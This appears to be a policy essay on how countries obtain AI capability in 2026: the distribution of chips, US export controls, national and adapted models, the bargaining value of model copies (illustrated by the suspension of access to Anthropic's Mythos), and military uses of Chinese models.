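Adapting an existing model takes so little computing that almost any country could do it. Pre-training a model once takes about as many chips as running the chat service. The French company Mistral, for example, trained Mistral Large 3 in 2025 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips.

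But 2,700 chips are not enough to develop a frontier model. A developer must first run many experiments to find a design and a data mixture that work, some large runs fail, and the trained model then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning. The leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for pre-training alone, and their next models will need more. A government that trains a national model with a few thousand chips is therefore likely to get one well behind the best model it could have downloaded.

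### Where the world's chips are

Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, and that the share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, including those it makes itself, but only about 10% of the computing performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.

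This leaves about 18% of the compute for all other countries combined. If that share applied to the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January, those countries had about 2.7 million. That would be enough for more than 300 chat services of the size in the example, although most of these chips are already used for other work.

Counting chips by owner gives different national shares from counting them by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips in their data centres abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by then, though this is very rough, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to nearly 10%, so smuggling may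 explain most of the difference between the two figures for China.

The largest data centres are even more concentrated. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has only three of the top 60, counting those under construction. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

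Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, but they are American too. A country that wants to avoid American designs therefore has to buy from Huawei, which produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia and whose Chinese customers want all of it.

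### What American export controls allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips American companies may sell abroad. Its rules also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. In January 2026, it relaxed its rules for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed companies to apply for licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and officials now consider each application on its merits. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. However, sales did not follow immediately, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments as stalled in "regulatory limbo".

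The Bureau of Industry and Security has since concentrated on Chinese companies that get chips outside China. In May, it reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever its offices are. That requirement dates from 2023, but it covered only the chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned.

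The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close that gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

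Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B300 scores 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, so about 220 of them would reach the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, a Chinese company could rent enough chips at one data centre to serve about a million chat users without triggering the rule. Pre-training a new Kimi K3 on those chips would take about three years. The bureau counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between them.

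The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. In Epoch AI's trade data, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

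Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. A bank in Brazil can therefore rent computing from a local Amazon data centre much as before, but a Brazilian company that wants to build its own data centre needs a licence for the chips. The rule restricts who receives the computing, and neither is a Chinese company, so it seems to leave both free to run a Chinese model. If Moonshot rented the same chips to sell Kimi to Brazilians, the restriction would apply.

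The November rule confirmed a more generous policy toward most other countries by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights.

### China's attempt at a complete system

Governments have responded in four ways: building the whole system at home, training national models on imported chips, adapting open-weight models, and renting American models and data centres. Several countries use more than one of these approaches, but only China is seriously attempting to build the whole system at home.

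Even China has not yet managed it. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much still depends on foreign parts.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
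| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. China makes too little of it, so Huawei designed its 950PR chip to use ordinary memory. The 950PR is better suited to processing a question, which takes a lot of calculation, than to generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out this year. With only the Chinese supply, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

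CFR, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion with different assumptions. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

Huawei's chips look much better for running a finished model. An Ascend 950DT has less than a sixth of a B300's peak speed but half its memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes it costs about half as much. If memory bandwidth limits the service, Kimi K3's ten million users would need about 4,300 Huawei chips, at a total price of $86 million, the same as for B300s. If computing speed is the limit, they would need about 14,400, at $290 million. Nvidia's better software would probably widen the difference in practice. But either number of chips is a small part of Huawei's production, so China can run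 its own models for a great many people even while it falls further behind in total computing power.

Customers are already changing suppliers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek's V4 model ran on Huawei's chips from the day it was released, according to *Wccftech*'s "Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout". The article also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion domestic market by 2030. China could therefore become largely independent of Nvidia while remaining far behind the United States.

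Money may be as serious a constraint as memory. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese companies will find it hard to pay for ten times as much computing out of that income, even if Huawei could supply it.

### National models on imported chips

Many governments describe their plans as "sovereign AI", though the term can mean very different things. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compared them with 117 policy documents from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories in their study. They found that the documents tend to name finished products, such as language models, and leave out the materials, packaging and networking equipment those products need.

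South Korea has set the strictest test of whether a model counts as national. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of Naver's model came from Alibaba's Qwen. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced. South Korea still relies on American chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of them to the government and companies including Samsung, Hyundai and Naver.

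That is over a hundred times as many chips as the chat service in the example needs. South Korea also makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, at Samsung and SK Hynix, so few countries are better placed to train their own models. But it still needs chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes.

India began with a smaller budget per person. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission rents chips to Indian developers at subsidised prices. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s. Sarvam's first large release after that, in May 2025, was adapted from a model by France's Mistral, and critics in India asked what was national about it. In February 2026 the company presented models of 30 and 105 billion weights, both trained from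 scratch. The larger one has less than a twentieth as many weights as Kimi K3, but it could still be the better choice for a cheap telephone service in Hindi or Tamil.

The European Union has a company that can train large models, Mistral, but much less computing power than it wants. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. One gigafactory would have over 30 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Mistral Large 3.

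This seems unlikely to change Europe's position. *Europe 2031*'s *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, and all other countries outside the United States about 11%. That leaves the United States with about 69%, close to its share today.

A small share could still be enough to run copies. The forecast puts Europe's 5% at 21 gigawatts. Even with today's chips, that would power about 8 million B300s, enough to run the hard-working agents in the earlier example for nearly 380 million people. Europe would have trouble training a model as good as the best American one, because American companies would have more than ten times as much compute.

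### Adapting somebody else's weights

Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper, and governments have been pragmatic about whose model they use. Singapore put S$70 million into a programme for Southeast Asian language models in December 2023. Several versions of its SEA-LION model used weights from Meta and Google. In November 2025 the programme released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen instead, which handled the region's languages better and was small enough to run on a good laptop.

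Companies and universities in richer countries have done the same.

| Country | Model | Released | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam-M | May 2025 | Mistral (French) |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think | September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen (Chinese) |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v4, Qwen version | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen (Chinese) |
| Japan | Rakuten AI 3.0 | March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) |

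Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built its model with support from a government programme and presented it as the largest in Japan. Users soon noticed that the model's configuration file identified it as DeepSeek-V3. K2 Think's developers in Abu Dhabi were open about using Qwen, a Chinese model, and ran K2 Think on chips from the American company Cerebras. An Emirati model could combine Chinese weights with American hardware without depending on either country's API.

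These few cases are consistent with Qwen's 69% share of new adaptations, which Sequoia Capital cited, but they do not prove that most national models are built on Chinese ones. If American officials are right that Chinese developers distilled American models, Rakuten and Singapore may also have indirectly acquired some of the abilities of American models.

Adapting an existing model is also a sensible first step towards training a new one. Sarvam and the K2 Think team both started with other people's weights and trained their own base models within about a year. Their engineers had already learned to prepare data, run reinforcement learning and keep a service working, all skills they needed for the larger project. South Korea's contest rules exclude this route, which makes the winners more independent but probably more expensive.

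### Renting from American companies

In most countries, hospitals, firms and ministries use American AI through an app, an API or a cloud company. This requires no chips or specialised staff and gives them the best models on sale, but it leaves the country without its own AI infrastructure.

The Gulf states have tried to rent and own at the same time. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That same month, Saudi Arabia founded Humain, a state-backed AI company that would build data centres and develop Arabic models. Its first order was for 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

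Under the earlier assumptions, 35,000 such chips could serve more than 160 million chat users, far more than either country's population. The Gulf states evidently plan to sell computing to others. But this depends on American permission, and at Stargate UAE American companies also operate the machines. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

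The American government wants more arrangements of this kind. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. Packages the department selects get priority for federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but must still comply with export controls. The department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work.

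The programme gives an ally a working system and somebody to maintain it, which a downloaded Chinese model does not. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues more broadly that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The package may be less attractive to a customer who wants independence. If it includes a closed model, the customer can own the building and the chips and still lose the model when a contract ends. A careful buyer could take the American chips and insist on the right to run other models on them.

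The November export rule also makes the same outcome more likely. It exempts American-owned data centres in five large or fast-growing markets, so renting computing capacity there is now simpler than building it. That could slow the spread of national infrastructure even in countries that have no dispute with the United States.

### How likely each pattern is

Nearly every country will rent some American AI through 2031. This depends mainly on American companies continuing to sell abroad, which they have strong reasons to do as long as exports pay for their research. They may keep their best models at home, as Anthropic does with Model 2, and a serious political dispute could cut off individual countries.

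Adapting open-weight models is also very likely to spread, probably to most countries with a few good computer science departments. The computing is cheap, and hundreds of chips are enough to begin. Its spread depends mainly on whether Chinese or American developers keep publishing strong models.

Perhaps ten to twenty countries with money, engineers and permission to buy chips are likely to train national models from scratch. South Korea, India, France and the United Arab Emirates have already done it. There is perhaps a 5% chance that any of these countries will match the best American model by 2031. In Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing behind the notable models in the database. The most likely exceptions are models for one language or industry, where good local data can make up for a smaller training run. Governments may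 lose interest if free downloadable models keep performing better than the ones they paid for.

A complete domestic system, from chips to models, is very unlikely outside China by 2031. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands each hold an essential part of the chip supply chain, but building the rest would take any of them more than five years. China will probably run most of its AI on domestic chips by 2031, if Morgan Stanley's forecast is about right and Chinese factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so China will probably still have far less computing power than the United States.

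## Whether a copy gives a country more bargaining power

Most countries that run a downloaded or home-grown model will still want the best American models for some of their work. A copy could help them get better terms by improving their outside option, which is what they get without a deal. A simple bargaining model shows how much that improvement is worth.

### What a fallback is worth

Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to a country. Without a deal, the country would have a fallback worth 20 and the supplier would get nothing, so a deal adds 80 for the two sides to divide. If they divide it equally, the supplier gains 40 and the country keeps 60. With V for the value of access and d for the value of the fallback,

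supplier's gain = (V − d) / 2

what the country keeps = (V + d) / 2

If the country acquires a copy worth 70, a deal adds only 30. The supplier gets 15 of that, and the country ends up with 85. Even if the country never uses the copy for serious work, it comes out 25 ahead because the supplier knows the country could walk away.

The equal split is an assumption. If the supplier could instead claim three quarters of what a deal adds, it would gain 60 without the copy and 22.5 with it. The country would keep 40 without the copy and 77.5 with it, a difference of 37.5. So a country that bargains badly gains more from a good fallback.

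In the bargaining model, it doesn't matter who made the copy. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi improves a country's fallback as much as a domestic model of the same quality would, and it costs far less. It also improves every other customer's fallback.

Being able to make a copy may be better than having one. Suppose a copy worth 70 would cost 10 to build. If the supplier believes the country would build it after talks broke down, the country's fallback is worth 60 and it keeps 80. If the country builds the copy first, it keeps 85 but has spent 10, which leaves 75. The threat to build works only if the supplier believes it. South Korea could make it convincingly, but a country without engineers could not, and any country that needs a year to build its copy has to manage without one for that year. A copy that the country has already downloaded is a more convincing fallback.

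American companies mostly sell access to their models at published prices, so governments tend to bargain over other things, such as investment, regulation or the right to buy chips. In May 2025, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates build large data centres with American chips. According to the White House, the Emirates promised as part of the agreement to finance data centres in the United States at least as large.

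### Allies ask for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models provided the clearest test of what allies can obtain in 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. In late April the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Some of the new users would have been in Japan, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, a summary of a Nikkei report. Officials worried about misuse and also that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own work with Mythos. A supplier short of capacity loses little when a customer walks away, so a good fallback gives the customer less leverage than the bargaining model implies.

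Canada got access in early June (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026). The European Union received an offer at about the same time, after weeks of negotiation. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Bloomberg called the order unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, reportedly kept the older preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

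G7 leaders met in France the following week and discussed a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI at a closed lunch, but Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports no binding outcome. The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

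The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1. Two weeks later, Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House wanted an American review of new models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. That institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, so even a government with rare expertise to offer could not count on keeping its role in testing. In October,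 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework for releasing models, so outsiders could not tell whether it allowed companies to share them with foreign governments.

The order had also cut off American customers, and Anthropic argued that the bypass that prompted it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. These are likelier reasons for the reversal in June than Chinese competition, since Moonshot didn't release Kimi K3 until July.

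The EU had a useful fallback from another American company while ENISA waited for Mythos. The agency could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and later GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic may well have made Anthropic keener to serve the EU, but competition doesn't protect the EU from the US government, which can restrict both companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from either developer.

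### When the seller prefers not to sell

The Mythos episode does not fit the simple bargaining model because the American side had two parties with different interests. Anthropic wanted more users, while the White House saw some value in keeping the AI model away from foreigners. The bargaining model can include that value as a benefit the American side keeps if there is no deal. The two sides then agree only if access is worth more than that benefit and the country's fallback combined.

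| Country's fallback | Value of withholding to the American side | What the American side gets | What the country ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| 20 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 70 | 50 | 50, without a deal | 70 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

When the American side values withholding at 50, a copy raises the country's result from 35 to 70, but it also ends the deal, and with it the country's access to the best models. A government that wants a copy mainly to obtain American access could therefore be disappointed.

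The last row shows how a copy might help a country regain access to American models. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, the United States gains little by denying allies an American model with the same ability. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes American officials in July as torn over how tightly to control frontier models and how to spread American AI abroad. These two aims conflict more when Chinese models are good, because a customer who cannot get Fable can use Kimi. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that some countries already prefer China's open models.

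### From dependence on models to dependence on chips

A government with its own copy of Kimi still needs computing power to run it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why this could leave the government little better off. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). In 2012, for example, the banking network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure, and Iran had no comparable network to turn to.

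AI has chokepoints at several levels, and the June order used one at the level of models. A copy removes that one, but American companies still control most AI chips and computing power. Suppose a country that refuses a deal has an even chance of losing its chips, and losing them would return it to a fallback of 20. Its fallback with the copy then averages 45 instead of 70, and the supplier's gain rises from 15 to 27.5. If the country were certain to lose its chips, the copy would add nothing to its bargaining power.

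A country can reply that chips are harder to take back than access to a model. Anthropic switched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off for the whole world within a day. Chips in a country's own data centre keep working after an embargo, and if they last five years, the country loses about a fifth of its capacity each year. That leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier. The embargo would hurt sooner if new models need more memory or demand is growing. A government that rents its computing from an American cloud company doesn't have this protection.

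A local copy also avoids the panopticon effect. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A foreign ministry may not want its drafts on an American company's machines for a month. If it runs Kimi in its own building, no American company sees the drafts.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are American allies, and each controls an essential part of the chip supply chain. Together they could do serious damage to American AI. In practice the threat is weak, because carrying it out would lose their companies their best customers and because all three countries rely on the United States for defence. The most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML also contain a light source made in San Diego, which gives American officials some control over where the machines go.

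European governments have not tried to use this leverage in public. In late June, while the restrictions on Fable and Mythos were still in force, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. The EU did refuse to bargain over its "sovereign legislation", which its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios was "not up for negotiation". An Emirati minister asked that trusted partners help design the controls rather than have them imposed.

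Just Security proposes formal agreements among like-minded countries to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cutoff, but notes that none exist. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Agreeing to protect a supply network does not by itself guarantee partners access to what it produces.

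Using chokepoints also encourages other countries to look for ways around them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the June order a "massive wake-up call". His colleague A.J. Bhadelia told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Both have a commercial interest in this view, because Cohere sells an alternative to American models. Even so, an order that switched off a government's AI within a day gives governments a good reason to keep a copy.

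### Second place in a cyberattack or a war

In a contest, the value of a second-best model depends on the opponent's model. Suppose an attacker's model can find every flaw the defender's model can, plus 20 more. The defender can repair every flaw its own model finds and still leave the attacker 20 to exploit. A copy worth 70 as a fallback in ordinary use might be worth 25 here, and the country would pay nearly as much for American access as it did before it had the copy.

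Kimi K3's weak results in the July cybersecurity tests support this argument. The argument also explains why the EU spent months trying to get Mythos when it could download Chinese models for free.

The best argument that a weaker copy still helps is that most opponents don't have the best model either. A hospital mainly needs protection from criminals, who often use the same free models the hospital can download. A country can also deter an attack without being the strongest if it can do enough damage in return.

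A military needs more than a good model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation threatens American military strength because the Pentagon builds its systems on commercial frontier models. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to pay AI companies for a period of exclusive use before each public release. A June executive order already asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access. The full 30 days, added to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release, would give the American military a lead of about three months.

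A three-month lead is valuable if the military can put a model to use quickly. But Elbaum warns that rivals may copy a model before the Pentagon finishes integrating it into its systems. If integration takes a year, a country that does it faster could have the better weapon even with a slightly worse model. Elbaum therefore also recommends faster integration, automatic safety checks and tuning models on fresh data from the field, none of which a rival can obtain by querying an API.

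### DeepSeek and Qwen in the Chinese military

There is good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models, but very little evidence of how well they work for it. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek, according to Just Security. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters counted a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions. American officials accuse DeepSeek of willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations.

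Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is not evidence that the assessments were right. A tender shows only what a military unit wanted to buy, and Reuters could not confirm that the military had built all of the systems. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek or Qwen has changed the result of a military operation.

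The contribution of American models is even harder to isolate. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a military unit that used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models to summarise computer code. The unit found no significant difference between its models and GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and summarising code is easy by current standards. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank large security models to fit inside street cameras, which can then pick out faces in poor light. Cheung finds that most such surveillance research used Chinese teacher models, though these may in turn have learned from American ones. He judges distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

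Military users also do not need distillation. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama for intelligence work. OpenAI's terms forbid national security uses without its approval, but a user with the weights can ignore any terms. In a negotiation, the United States therefore cannot offer to restore this capability or threaten to remove it.

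### A leader that needs no deals

So far the leader has wanted something from other countries, but in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers a leader that might stop needing them. Economic growth today depends partly on the number of workers, which rises slowly. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, and these would produce more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy got larger.

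A fixed lag matters more as growth accelerates. If a follower stays exactly one year behind, the leader's economy is 19% larger than the follower's when both double every four years, twice as large when they double every year, and 16 times as large when they double every three months. The leader could come to produce most of the world's output without conquering anyone. At that point, the 15 or 40 that it might gain from a deal with a smaller country would hardly be worth negotiating for.

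Copying would be extremely valuable in such a world. With a doubling time of three months, a follower that cut its lag from a year to three months would reduce the leader's advantage from sixteenfold to twofold. But the leader would have its strongest reason yet to keep its models private. Distillation also doesn't supply factories, power stations or robots, so a follower would have to build these as fast as the leader did.

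The best reply is that the leader cannot begin such growth alone. It would need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and minerals from many countries, at least until it had replaced them. Other countries' bargaining power would be greatest before the growth began, so they would have to use it then, when many of their governments might not yet believe the forecast.

Rivals could also use force. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the project. It would start with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if necessary, physically attack its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The leading country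 would then have to reach an understanding with any state that could carry out such attacks.

This kind of deterrence is less dependable than the nuclear kind, because a rival might not notice a breakthrough in a research method, or might attack a harmless project by mistake, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. It would also help only the few states that could threaten an American data centre, such as China and Russia. Kenya could not, however good its copy of Kimi. So in the extreme case, bargaining power would come mainly from military strength and control of scarce supplies. Copying would still matter to China, because a shorter lag would make it harder for the United States to break away.

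### China's minerals and the autumn summits

American companies don't sell their leading models to China, so China has little to gain from more bargaining power as their customer. It bargains with the US government over chips and trade, and its greatest leverage has come from minerals. Just Security notes that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. In July 2025, the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after blocking them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In the November trade truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them.

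China then showed that it had a fallback for chips too. Soon after Nvidia's H20 chip became available again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They could do this partly because Huawei made chips of its own, although refusing Nvidia's hurt companies that needed to train new models. American officials had been arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which makes sense only if those developers have an alternative.

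AI became a separate subject in talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

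China's strong models probably helped put AI on the agenda, since an agreement on guardrails would achieve little without the other country that builds advanced systems. But China's armed forces would have made it an important partner anyway. In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The summits also did not stop the United States from tightening its controls. Its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. China's models may have helped China get a hearing on safety, but there is no public sign that they led to any easing of the chip controls.

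### Poorer countries between two suppliers

Free models improve the fallback most for countries that could never have trained their own. These countries often have little else to bargain with, since they have no supplier as important as ASML and few chips of their own. Many would have to run a downloaded model on a foreign company's cloud, so if they were refused service, they could lose both the American model and the machines they need to run the copy.

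A country's best hope for bargaining power is that the United States and China both want it as a customer. Egypt was in a similar position in 1956, when the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. The Soviet Union lent the money instead, and Egypt built the dam. A government today could ask an American consortium for better terms by pointing to a Chinese offer of models, chips and engineers. A Chinese model alone would give it less leverage, because the American side would know that the country had nowhere to run it. Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so for now China can compete better on models than on hardware.

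Some poorer countries also have electricity that AI companies need. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415, according to Just Security. Paraguay, for example, exports much of its hydroelectric power and could offer some of it to a data centre in return for guaranteed computing time. It should have the guarantee written into the contract and insist on the right to run any model it chooses.

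## Who gains from AI when models spread

A country can gain from a copied model without negotiating, because its people may pay less for AI. Their savings can come out of the profits of the American company that made the original model. Towns and countries that host data centres also gain taxes and jobs.

### Profits, cheaper services and local taxes

Suppose an American model does a task that is worth $5 to a customer and costs $0.50 to run. Without a close rival, its maker charges $3, earns $2.50 and leaves the customer $2 better off. Then several companies begin offering a slightly worse copy, whose work is worth $4.50 to the customer, and competition among them pushes its price down to $0.60. A customer who switches to the copy would be $3.90 better off. To keep that customer, the American company has to cut its price to $1.10, and its profit falls to $0.60.

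The company and the customer still split $4.50, but the customer's share has risen from $2 to $3.90. This is the outside-option argument applied to ordinary buyers. The lower price also brings in people who bought nothing before. Someone whose task is worth $2 would not have paid $3, but gains $0.90 at the new price.

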